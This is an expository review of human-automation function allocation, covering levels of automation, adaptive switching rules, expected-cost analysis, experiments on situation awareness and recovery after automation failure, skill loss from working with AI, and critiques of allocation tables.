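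Kaber and Endsley meant their scheme to cover manufacturing, remote-controlled machines, air traffic control and piloting. *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, a NASA-funded study by Mississippi State University and SA Technologies, later sorted the automatic flight modes of the MD-11 airliner into the scheme's ten levels. Most modes were low on the scale, and often they only helped pilots carry out actions. To study the higher levels, the researchers had to imagine a flight computer that could generate flight plans, evaluate them and choose the best. The exercise clearly showed what the aircraft's automation left to the pilots, though it did not by itself show whether they should have had more help.

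Kaber himself later raised doubts about how useful levels of automation are to designers. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could address some of those concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning were more critical in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, questioning whether the model predicts performance well enough to guide design and whether the existing data apply to complex workplaces at all.

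Their objection applies mainly to step 3 of the procedure, where designers have to judge how a level of automation will affect the operator, often before they have built anything. A profile can still accurately describe who does what even if nobody can predict how well those people and machines will perform.

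## Changing the allocation while the system runs

Designers must choose a level of automation for each stage before knowing how busy the controller will be at any given moment. The alternative is to let the division of work between human and machine change while the system runs.

The idea came out of a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois in 1974. Researchers building artificial intelligence for cockpits found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. The Fitts list was little help in deciding who should do what. In a passage that Inagaki quotes, the engineer William Rouse recalled asking why a function should belong strictly to one performer when either a person or a computer could often do it acceptably. Rouse saw such functions as an opportunity, because designers can let the choice depend on circumstances, such as who has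 time.

An allocation can also change for reasons other than improving performance. Inagaki describes a crew who have set up an automatic landing when strong winds force them to use another runway. That runway lacks the equipment for automatic landings, so they have to fly the approach by hand. The allocation is dynamic, but the crew didn't change it to improve performance. Inagaki calls an allocation adaptive only if it has a criterion for when to switch, though most researchers use "dynamic" and "adaptive" almost interchangeably.

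### How the switching works

An adaptive system repeats a loop while it runs:

1. Measure something about the operator, the task or the surroundings.
2. Compare the measurement with a rule that the designers wrote in advance.
3. If the rule calls for it, move a function or change its level of automation, with or without the operator's consent.
4. Show the operator who now has the function, and measure again.

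*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) lists three triggers for changing the allocation: critical events, a drop in performance, and the operator's physiological activity. It also cites a requirement that the system involve several tasks. This makes sense because relieving an operator of one task helps most when they have another to attend to.

Events are the easiest trigger to use, because the system only has to detect them. Aegis, a naval combat system, has event-triggered modes. One requires a person to press the fire button, while another lets the ship defend itself without anyone's intervention, because an attack may leave less time than an operator needs. The weakness is that designers have to assume an event affects every operator's workload in much the same way.

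Measuring the operator avoids that assumption. Heart rate and pupil size are useful for monitoring supervisors, who may touch the controls so rarely that the computer has little else to measure. But the sensors can be expensive or oversensitive, and some people dislike wearing them. The computer can also track performance, but performance drops only after the operator needed help. For example, if the computer takes over when the operator misses a conflict between two airliners, it is too late to help with that conflict.

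A system could change the allocation earlier if it used a model to predict when the operator is likely to have trouble. Inagaki cites an experiment in which Kaber and Riley treated worsening performance on a secondary task as a sign that people needed help with the main one, and the help was beneficial. How well this approach works elsewhere depends on how well the model fits the operator.

### Oscillation, surprise and the cost of a handover

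Reallocating a task changes the workload that the system is measuring, which can make the allocation oscillate. Suppose software scores a controller's workload from 0 to 100, and resolving conflicts accounts for 25 points. The computer takes over the conflicts when the score reaches 70 and returns them when it falls below 50. Taking over at 70 lowers the score to 45, so the computer returns the conflicts, the score rises to 70 again, and the cycle repeats even though the traffic hasn't changed.

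Designers can prevent this by making the gap between the thresholds larger than 25 points. With a lower threshold of 40, the computer keeps handling the conflicts until the traffic eases.

Inagaki reports mixed evidence on how much rapid cycling affects performance. Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Another group found faster reactions on a tactical task and no harm to flight management. Operators can presumably anticipate switches on a fixed schedule more easily than switches triggered by workload, so the first experiment may understate the problem.

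A change in allocation can be dangerous when it surprises the operators. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes an ATR-72 airliner that flew into icing conditions near Chicago in 1994. The crew could see ice on the wings, but did not know that the autopilot was working against a tendency to turn right. The autopilot disengaged, as designed, when it reached the limit of what it could correct. The aircraft rolled sharply to the right, and the crew never regained control.

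In another accident in the same review, an Airbus A300 levelled off near Florida after its automatic throttle had disengaged. The signs of this were an indicator that went from green to amber and a button light that went out. The pilots apparently thought the throttle was still controlling their speed. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed they had set, and stalled.

Both accidents involved the handover of control to a person, although neither aircraft had adaptive automation in Inagaki's sense. The ATR-72 pilots took over when the aircraft was hardest to fly, without the warning they would have had from feeling the controls.

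Even a handover that everyone notices takes time. Suppose the computer saves a controller 10 seconds of work a minute, but the controller spends 20 seconds briefing it and another 20 catching up afterward. The computer then has to keep the task for more than four minutes to save the controller any time.

### Who operates the switch

Letting operators decide when to switch avoids many surprises. It also fits the widely held principle of human-centred automation that the person should keep final authority. But Rouse pointed out in 1988 that people need help most when they have the least attention to arrange it. Someone with time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without one.

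The experiments Inagaki collects give mixed support for letting people decide when to automate. In one, people managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to automate a tracking task. In another, leaving the choice to people was less beneficial when workload could change abruptly. In a third, tired people were less likely to turn on the automation when they were supposed to.

Operators' choices also depend on their trust in the machine and their confidence in themselves. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* describes experiments in which people could use three automatic controllers. A statistical model combining trust in the automation, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the controllers. A fault affected trust over several trials, so an operator may keep avoiding a controller for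 some time after it starts working again.

If the machine decides when to switch control, the operator has to watch for bad decisions to switch as well as bad manoeuvres. As a compromise, the machine can propose a switch and wait for permission, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale applied to the allocation itself. This works only if the operator has time to answer.

### An expected-cost rule

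Whoever switches a task between human and machine needs a reason to prefer one over the other. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a simple rule for failure detection: assign it to the one whose mistakes do less harm on average. Applying the rule requires knowing how often each misses failures and raises false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones, and how often failures occur.

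Here is an invented example. A miss costs 1,000, a false alarm costs 10, and correct decisions cost nothing. The automation misses 2% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases. The person misses 10% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 2% of harmless cases. If a proportion *p* of cases are hazards, the expected costs per case are:

Automation: 0.02 × 1,000 × *p* + 0.10 × 10 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 19*p*

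Person: 0.10 × 1,000 × *p* + 0.02 × 10 × (1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 99.8*p*

The person and the automation do equally well when 0.8 = 80.8*p*, so *p* = 1/101, or about 1%. When hazards are rarer than that, the person is the better choice, because most cases are harmless and the automation's false alarms add up. When hazards are more common, the person's misses do more harm than those false alarms. If hazards are rare on clear nights and common in storms, the designers could use this rule to switch between the person and the automation as the weather changes.

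This is still a comparison between a person and a machine on a single scale, which Jordan objected to, but it does take circumstances into account. Its more practical limitation is that it picks one performer when the system could use both. Suppose their errors are independent. The system could respond when either raises an alarm, or only when both do:

| Hazards | Automation alone | Person alone | Either alarms | Both alarm |
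|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of cases | 1.02 | 0.30 | 1.18 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 5% | 1.95 | 5.19 | 1.22 | 5.92 |

When hazards are rare, requiring the person and the automation to agree before responding costs less than half as much as relying on the person alone. When hazards are common, responding if either detects one costs much less than relying on the automation alone. At both ends of the table, combining the two sensibly is better than choosing the better performer. The advantage would shrink if the person and the automation tended to miss the same hazards, or if the person's time were expensive.

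Engineers often measure a detector's sensitivity by *d*′, the distance between its average readings for hazards and for harmless cases, in units of the random variation in those readings. On the standard assumptions, *d*′ is about 3.3 for both the person and the automation in the example. They are equally good at telling hazards from harmless cases, but the automation raises the alarm more readily. The designers could therefore adjust its threshold when the weather changes, without transferring any task between the person and the automation.

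According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the highest sensitivity a person and a machine can achieve together is the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities, about 4.7 here. To get close to that, designers have to tune the two as a pair. *Systems with Human Monitors* reports that setting an automated monitor to its own best threshold, as is usually done, does not give the best performance once a person is checking its alarms.

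The rule also ignores the disruption handovers cause and treats error rates as fixed, although someone who has just taken over will probably miss more than usual. An option with a good average outcome can still carry a small chance of disaster, which may be one reason Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value.

### Stopping or going on the runway

Time affects the choice most strongly when every second of delay makes a decision worse. If an engine fails during takeoff, the pilot must either stop on the remaining runway or take off and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop below a speed called V1, which crews calculate for each takeoff, and to continue at or above it.

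The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to stop if necessary. At 150 knots an aircraft covers about 77 metres a second. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

Inagaki built a probability model of this decision and proved that the pilot should make it in some situations and the computer in others. His model includes false alerts, pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and harm that depends on how wrong or late the decision is. The pilot should have authority far below V1, while the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the situation.

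A better display may help the pilot respond in time, but it may not work as well as letting authority shift between person and computer. The words "engine failure" mean stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to interpret them. Inagaki's analysis shows that a pilot who always keeps authority would need a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead. When he and two colleagues tested improved displays, people's decisions were still less accurate than with shifting authority.

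The proof depends on the model's assumptions, and engineers would need real error rates and costs before giving a computer this authority in an airliner. But it does refute the claim that a person should have the final say in every situation, since ordinary human hesitation is enough to produce an exception in the model.

Drivers often have even less time. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares a computer that warns a driver to brake with one that brakes by itself. Suppose the computer detects 95% of dangerous situations and, when the driver is not braking, detects this 99% of the time. If 80% of drivers respond to a warning in time, warnings prevent 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 75%, of the accidents. Automatic braking prevents about 94% because it doesn't depend on the driver's response. Both systems make the same number of mistakes in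 safe traffic, but needless braking may cause a collision from behind, while a needless warning is annoying.

In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked unsafe lane changes, even though blocking prevented more collisions than a warning did. People may not mind a machine doing what they have failed to do, but resent one that stops them from doing what they want. A compromise is to stiffen the steering wheel enough to discourage the lane change while still letting a determined driver make it. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so drivers would probably be less tolerant of a real system that sometimes did.

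### Learning how the operator behaves

Engineers can now partly automate the search for a switching strategy. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) describes a method for systems such as cars in which a person and a computer share control. The method starts with ACT-R, a psychological simulation of a driver's perception, thinking and actions in steps of about 50 milliseconds. A learning program feeds the simulated driver different sequences of events and builds a much simpler model, with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

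The method then treats driving as a game between the automation and everything it does not control, including the driver. Software searches for a strategy that keeps the car out of unsafe states whatever the modelled driver does. Each level of automation is a set of actions available to the computer, such as sounding an alert or braking. Engineers test any safe strategy the software finds against the full simulation. If it finds none, they can give the computer more actions or learn a more detailed model of the driver.

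This is more informative than a single workload threshold because it can show designers what information about the driver the computer needs. A gentle alert may be enough if a sensor detects inattention early, but the computer may need the authority to brake if detection comes late. The guarantee covers only drivers who behave like the model, which comes from a simulation of people. Hajnorouzi and colleagues tried the method on a simplified driving scenario and had not yet applied the step that uses failed tests to refine the model.

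### Who allocates the allocation

Deciding who does a function is itself a function, so dynamic allocation adds a sixth row, "choose who does the other five", to the table for the two airliners. The designers can assign this function to the controller, the computer or a supervisor, but somebody also has to choose the rule for switching and the penalties it uses.

Those costs can matter more than the ability of either the person or the machine. In the expected-cost example, raising the cost of a miss from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the hazard rate above which automation is the better choice from 1 case in 101 to 1 in 1,001. If 0.5% of cases are hazards, this change moves the job from the person to the machine, even though neither has become better at it.

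The choice of criterion can matter just as much. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated operators and automation closing off a leaking part of a nuclear plant at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time, but level 7 was best for the operators' workload. The simulation could not determine whether time or workload should take priority.

Costs can also determine what an operator does, even when the operator is formally in charge. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a case in which an alert indicates that a milk container is empty, and a control-room operator can either start cleaning it or go and look inside. An unnecessary inspection costs 750 shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. The alert is so reliable that, at those prices, the operator should start cleaning every time, even when the alert seems wrong. The operator has the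 authority to refuse, but has zero responsibility for the outcome by the measure used in the paper.

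## What experiments show when more is automated

Designers who choose a level of automation, or write a rule for changing it, have to predict how people will perform at that level. Most research since the 1990s has tested the prediction that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces the operator's workload, but leaves the operator less aware of what is going on and less able to cope when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

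The degree of automation ranks systems by level and stage together, with higher levels and later stages ranking higher. It can't rank every pair of systems. For example, version A of the imaginary conflict system described earlier automates more of the decision, while version B automates more of everything else, so neither has the higher degree.

Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of what is going on. It includes noticing the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. Researchers often measure it by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking the operator questions, such as which aircraft are climbing.

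### Bainbridge's ironies

Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951 that people who only watch a machine become inattentive and lose their skill. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants, gives the classic explanation of why this makes takeovers so hard. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the job as they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and usually has to take over when something goes wrong.

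Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator changes the output with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After enough time spent monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. The operator then has trouble telling whether the plant's strange response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control.

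The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over immediately from a failed computer doesn't have that time. Operators who have not been doing the work are slow to resume it or unable to, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

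Finally, handling an unfamiliar fault requires general knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people gain mostly by controlling it and seeing the results. The first people to monitor automated plants had often run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants depended on skills that later generations of operators would not have.

Watching for trouble is also difficult, because even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice if it stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they happen.

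Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, as the ATR-72 autopilot did in the icing accident near Chicago. Because of this risk, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Other suggestions were to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or to give them practice on simulators, although simulators cannot prepare them for faults that nobody has thought of. The most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice at intervening.

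*Ironies of Automation* is mostly argument, with few measurements. It also discusses two kinds of loss together. An operator can lose track of the situation in minutes, while an established skill may take months or years to fade. Most experiments last a few hours, so they can test only whether operators lose track of the situation.

### Automating different parts of a task

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested the scheme in which a person, a computer or both can monitor, generate options, select one and implement it. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels, and the automation failed several times.

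Automating implementation improved performance most while everything worked, but people who no longer did the implementation themselves recovered worse from a failure. Automating selection lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. The rise in situation awareness does not fit the general prediction that people become less aware when a computer makes the decisions.

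Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. For the two converging airliners, this would be a reason to be cautious about letting the controller add manoeuvres to the computer's list, even though that seems a sensible way to keep the controller involved. The experiment doesn't show that every form of joint work reduces performance, since a better display or more practice might remove the effect.

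### Twelve pilots and a weapon

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, studied the narrower question of whether the pilot or the computer should release a weapon. Twelve pilots, whose flying experience ranged from about 100 to 5,500 hours, did three tasks at once in a simulator. They followed a path through the sky, corrected abnormal readings on a panel of lights and gauges, and searched the ground for targets. Each target was a cube, a sphere or a pyramid, and each shape required a different weapon.

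The pilots always did the first two tasks by hand. In the manual condition they did the targeting too. With full automation, the computer found the target, identified it and fired. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to fire. Each pilot flew three four-minute manual trials and one six-minute trial with each kind of automation.

According to Hancock, pilots followed the path least accurately under manual control and most accurately with full automation. (The average errors printed in the text, 1.19 for manual and 1.37 for automated trials, would make manual control more accurate, but this is presumably a mistake.) Pilots responded to abnormal readings faster with partial automation than with full automation, in 3.28 seconds instead of 3.81, but neither response time differed significantly from that under manual control. Their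 workload ratings did not change.

Hancock concludes that the results support leaving weapon release to the pilot. There may be good reasons to do that, but this experiment adds little to them. Full automation was better for flying accuracy, which the pilots treated as most important, and Hancock concedes that it is hard to say how much accuracy half a second is worth. Both differences between partial and full automation also barely reached the usual standard for significance. With 12 pilots, the test statistic has to exceed about 2.20, and the two values were 2.25 and 2.28.

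The experiment also included a small test of monitoring. In both automated trials, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target, and the pilots almost always noticed. But they knew before the fully automated trial that they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, which gave them an unusually good reason to watch.

### Combining 18 experiments

These experiments differ in their tasks, measures and often results. The main attempt to combine them is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings.

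For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by score, counting two scores as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau is roughly the share of pairs of conditions on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is +1 if the score always rises with more automation and −1 if it always falls.

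Here are the averages and two of the individual experiments. In the telerobot experiment, Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) studied people working with a remotely controlled robot.

| As automation increases | Control task, 1999 | Telerobot, 2000 | Average | Experiments in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after automation fails | +0.03 | −0.41 | −0.34 | 9 |
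| Workload | +0.80 | −0.78 | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | +0.60 | −0.63 | −0.29 | 11 |

The averages all have the predicted sign. The telerobot study fits the prediction on every measure, while the 1999 study, by two of the same researchers, fits it only on routine performance. The 1999 study's strong positive correlation for workload is hard to explain, because the paper reported lower workload when the computer selected the option, which happens only at the three highest of its ten levels. If the sign is a mistake, the average for workload should be about −0.38, which would strengthen the case for the prediction.

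These numbers measure how consistently the results point in one direction and are a poor guide to the size of the effects. An experiment with only two conditions can score only −1, 0 or +1. If more automation slows recovery and the difference is statistically significant, the experiment scores −1 whether the delay is a second or a minute.

The evidence for the benefits is also stronger than the evidence for the costs. The result for routine performance would be very unlikely if automation had no effect. The results for recovery and awareness passed a one-sided test, which counts evidence only in the predicted direction, but would not have passed the more usual two-sided test. A one-sided test is defensible when researchers have stated their prediction in advance.

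The most striking results come from six experiments in which the researchers compared automation on either side of the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. The average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. One explanation is that people who choose actions themselves have to think about the situation and so remember it better. Designers who worry about recovery should therefore keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

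For the two airliners, the risky step would be going from showing the controller that the aircraft will pass 1.4 miles apart to suggesting a detour. The National Research Council's default limit for risky decisions in air traffic control is level 4, which lets the computer make that suggestion. If the finding is right, a design can stay within the limit and still have much of the problem the limit was meant to prevent.

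But only two of the six experiments measured recovery, with results of −0.82 and −1.00, and two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis helped run both. The −0.90 is a good reason to run more experiments on this boundary, though a weak basis for a general design rule.

### Licensed operators in a simulated nuclear plant

Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the four that used other participants and found little support for the prediction. Airline pilots performed better with more automation, military personnel planning routes for unmanned aircraft performed worse, and the other two experiments found no effect. The four scores for routine performance average about +0.05, compared with about +0.66 for the remaining twelve. Only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, measured recovery after the automation failed, and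 it found no effect on recovery either.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised system helped them, with four degrees of automation including a manual one. Situation awareness had been predicted to fall as the degree of automation increased, but it rose. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

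Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the failure in the experiment was in the plant, where a valve would not close. The computerised system kept working and helping the crew. In air traffic control, a comparable plant failure would be an aircraft losing an engine, whereas a failure of the automation would be the conflict computer shutting down. More automation could easily help a controller deal with the engine failure but make it harder to deal with the computer shutdown.

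This objection seems right. Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier table lists the performance result of what appears to be the same experiment under routine performance, where Wickens and colleagues would presumably put it. The result is still useful for control room designers, since a large part of such a system's purpose is to help crews handle plant faults.

The measure of awareness is also open to question. After each scenario, the crews judged which plant measurements had been important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, and a person taking over needs to know its state. The crews' own ratings also showed more out-of-the-loop problems as the degree of automation rose. Such ratings can be wrong, but licensed operators may notice a risk that doesn't show up in a few simulated scenarios.

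### What the samples can show

Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that there were only eight crews. Suppose eight crews each work under two conditions, and the true difference is half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. The experiment has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require 34 crews, and licensed nuclear crews are expensive and hard to recruit. A null result from eight crews therefore can't rule out an effect that matters, although it makes a very large one less likely.

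Students are easier than experts to recruit in large numbers, and experiments with them can show that automation can cause a problem. Students usually learn the task in a few hours, so an experiment can test whether they lose track of the situation, but not whether they lose a skill that took years to acquire. Experts might recover better because they know what to look for, or worse if they have stopped checking after years of reliable automation.

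Failures are also unrealistically frequent in these experiments. Researchers need enough of them to analyse, so a participant may meet several in an hour, while a real operator may go years without one. People often miss the first failure and then become more watchful, so averaging over several failures probably overstates how prepared they would be at work.

On the other hand, researchers often make the automation fail at random. A controller can learn that a conflict predictor works poorly in thunderstorms and watch it more closely when one is coming. Participants can't learn such a pattern when failures are random, which could make them look worse than experienced operators. It isn't clear which of these distortions is larger. Researchers could find out by having experienced operators work for many hours with automation that fails once, for a reason the operators could in principle have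 anticipated.

### Whether levels predict anything

Before the nuclear experiment was published, Kaber opened a wider debate in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms Kaber discussed, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and don't address the right design question. Kaber accepted that experiments had produced inconsistent results, but wanted to improve the levels instead of abandoning them.

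The proposed improvement was to describe in much more detail how people respond at each level of automation. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, gives the levels of driving automation as an example. A fuller description would state how each level affects the driver's performance, workload and awareness, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong.

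Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help, because it would require even more data. They quoted Price's 1985 warning that function allocation methods depend on large quantities of human performance data that do not exist and probably never will. They also gave examples of people who had tried to use levels and given up. Several airlines had written policies that arranged cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in different combinations, so the airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose a suitable one. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

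According to Kaber's summary of the exchange, Wickens's proposed refinements would have to account for sudden changes in how people respond from one level to the next, such as the one that seems to occur between analysis and decision. If effects do change suddenly at particular points, designers need to know where those points are more than they need an exact position on the scale.

According to Kaber, Endsley replied that levels are useful but cover too few of the factors that matter. Her broader model treats the level as one of several variables, along with the interface and how people interact with the automation. *From Here to Autonomy*, which presents the model, also describes an "automation conundrum": as automation becomes more capable and reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over.

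Better automation can still make a system safer despite the conundrum. Suppose automation fails once in 100 hours and the operator recovers from 90% of the failures, leaving one unrecovered failure every 1,000 hours. If engineers make failures ten times rarer and the operator then recovers from only half of them, the system has one unrecovered failure every 2,000 hours. Even if the operator never recovered, the system would be as safe as before. The conundrum is more serious if the new failures are worse than the old ones, or if the designers have assumed that the operator will still recover 90% of the time.

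Sheridan, who helped create both the ten-level scale and the four-stage model, was the most doubtful about turning function allocation into a science. EE World quotes him as saying that this "may be an unachievable objective" and that the design of large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

On the evidence so far, the level of automation predicts routine performance on simple tasks fairly well, with more automation usually improving it. It is also plausible that more automation makes it harder for people to recover when the automation fails. But designers need numbers that the levels don't provide. To decide how much traffic a sector can safely handle, for example, a designer has to know whether a controller needs two minutes or four to take over, which can't be worked out from a correlation between rankings.

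In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on cars as also mixed. Some studies found that partial automation led to a poor level of mental workload, and others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

### People working with AI

Many newer experiments study people who use AI to write, program or make decisions. Such a combination should be compared with the better of the person and the AI working alone, since beating only the weaker one is no reason to combine them. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone for the finding that combinations do not consistently beat their stronger member. AI has improved so much since then that this is now mainly a historical result, but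 it does show that combining a person with an AI system was never guaranteed to improve results.

More recent studies have also measured how well people work after they stop using AI. Trifonov and Levit describe four experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025) with 3,562 participants. Working with generative AI improved participants' professional output, but the improvement did not consistently last when they later worked alone. They were also less motivated and more bored. In two studies of logical reasoning with 698 participants, AI made people more accurate, but they substantially overestimated how well they had done. An operator this overconfident might be slow to ask for help or check a result.

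AI's effect on learning depends heavily on how the AI helps. In one field experiment on learning mathematics, students with unrestricted access to AI did better while using it but worse afterwards without it. A version that teachers helped restrict largely avoided the loss. In another study, a carefully designed AI tutor produced substantial learning gains in undergraduate physics. In a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library later understood it less well, on average, and were worse at reading and debugging code.

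These studies mostly concern people who are still learning. Trifonov and Levit point out that failing to gain a skill and losing one require different comparisons. Researchers can show that AI has held back someone's learning by comparing that person with others who learned without it. To show that an experienced operator has lost a skill, they need to know how well the operator performed before.

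### Counting retained skill

Trifonov and Levit propose developmental function allocation, which treats the skill people retain as an outcome of the allocation, alongside the joint performance of person and machine. For each division of work, a designer would ask what people will later be able to understand, challenge, repair, adapt and teach.

People need not keep every task. Automating transcription or routine calculation may take away nothing important, but automating fault diagnosis may remove the practice that makes someone good at diagnosis. The effect can also depend on the person, because a task that is a chore for an expert may be the main way a trainee learns.

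For teaching, Trifonov and Levit suggest asking the AI to hold back the important step until the person has attempted it. A student might ask for help with a proof but tell the AI not to reveal the decisive idea, then adapt the argument to a new case alone. In air traffic control, when there is plenty of time, the computer might hide its suggested detour until the controller has proposed a manoeuvre. The controller would get practice, and the computer could still catch a bad choice.

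If thinking of a manoeuvre takes a controller 20 seconds longer than accepting one, that practice adds 10 minutes of work over a shift with 30 conflicts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the controller will have to work without the computer, and how much the practice helps then. Trifonov and Levit accept that a direct answer may be better than holding back help when someone lacks the necessary background, or when time or safety is more important.

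*The generative paradox* is a position paper, so it offers predictions to test but no evidence that the proposed method preserves skill. A test of the method would measure operators' unaided performance before the automation arrives and again months or years later, and compare them with a group that kept doing the work by hand.

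## The case for designing cooperation instead of dividing work

Trifonov and Levit want designers to count the skill that people keep, but they still start by dividing the work between a person and a machine. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that this is the wrong place to start. They thought designers should ask about the person and the machine, "How do we make them get along together?" and worry less about "who does what."

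### The substitution objection

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers who allocate functions by comparing people with machines assume that a machine can replace a person in one function and leave the rest of the job as it was.
2. In practice the rest of the job changes. People get new tasks and adapt their skills and routines to the machine.
3. These changes create new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, so the original comparison no longer describes the people doing the work.
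4. A table of who does what therefore cannot guide the design, and a more detailed table would have the same fault.

Critics of function allocation call the assumption in step 1 the substitution myth.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring heart surgery patients on a heart-lung machine. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, technicians had to prepare the equipment before every operation. They worked out which sensor fed which channel, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and moved the readings to the one window with a fixed scale. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the equipment never started up that way. An allocation table would assign "measure blood pressure" to the machine but omit the preparation, because nobody had to do it until the equipment arrived.

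The amount of work can change too. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) cites a "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations use any improvement to get more or faster work out of the system. Suppose an air traffic controller resolves 30 conflicts a shift at 40 seconds each, which takes 20 minutes, and a computer that suggests manoeuvres halves the time per conflict. The controller saves 10 minutes, but managers may respond by admitting more aircraft. Conflicts increase roughly with the square of the traffic, so 41% more aircraft would produce about 60 conflicts, which would again take 20 minutes to resolve. The controller would also have 41% more aircraft to talk to and hand over, and so would be busier than before. The "law" is only a tendency, since a regulator could cap the traffic.

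### The replies

The "abracadabra" in the title was a jibe at the four-stage model. Its creators, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, replied in 2008 that Dekker and Woods had caricatured the model and made several factual and conceptual errors in describing it. Their complaint seems fair about step 1. They had written in their 2000 paper that automation changes human activity instead of simply replacing it, and their procedure has designers check workload, awareness and loss of skill before choosing a level.

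Most of their reply concerned a different charge. Dekker, Woods and Hollnagel had dismissed situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as "folk models", everyday ideas without scientific standing. Parasuraman and colleagues answered that researchers measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and that claims about them can be proved wrong. If so, designers can study at least some of the changes that Dekker and Woods described as qualitative. But they may still be unable to predict those changes, because experiments on levels of automation have given inconsistent results. They may have to build a prototype to find out how the work changes.

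De Winter and Dodou defended the 1951 report. They pointed out that Fitts and his colleagues expected automation to change people's jobs, and suggested that research might have to shift towards reasoning, judgement and planning if machines took over most of the work. This is a better defence of the psychologists than of their list, because someone who uses the eleven statements as a rule never sees the warnings around them.

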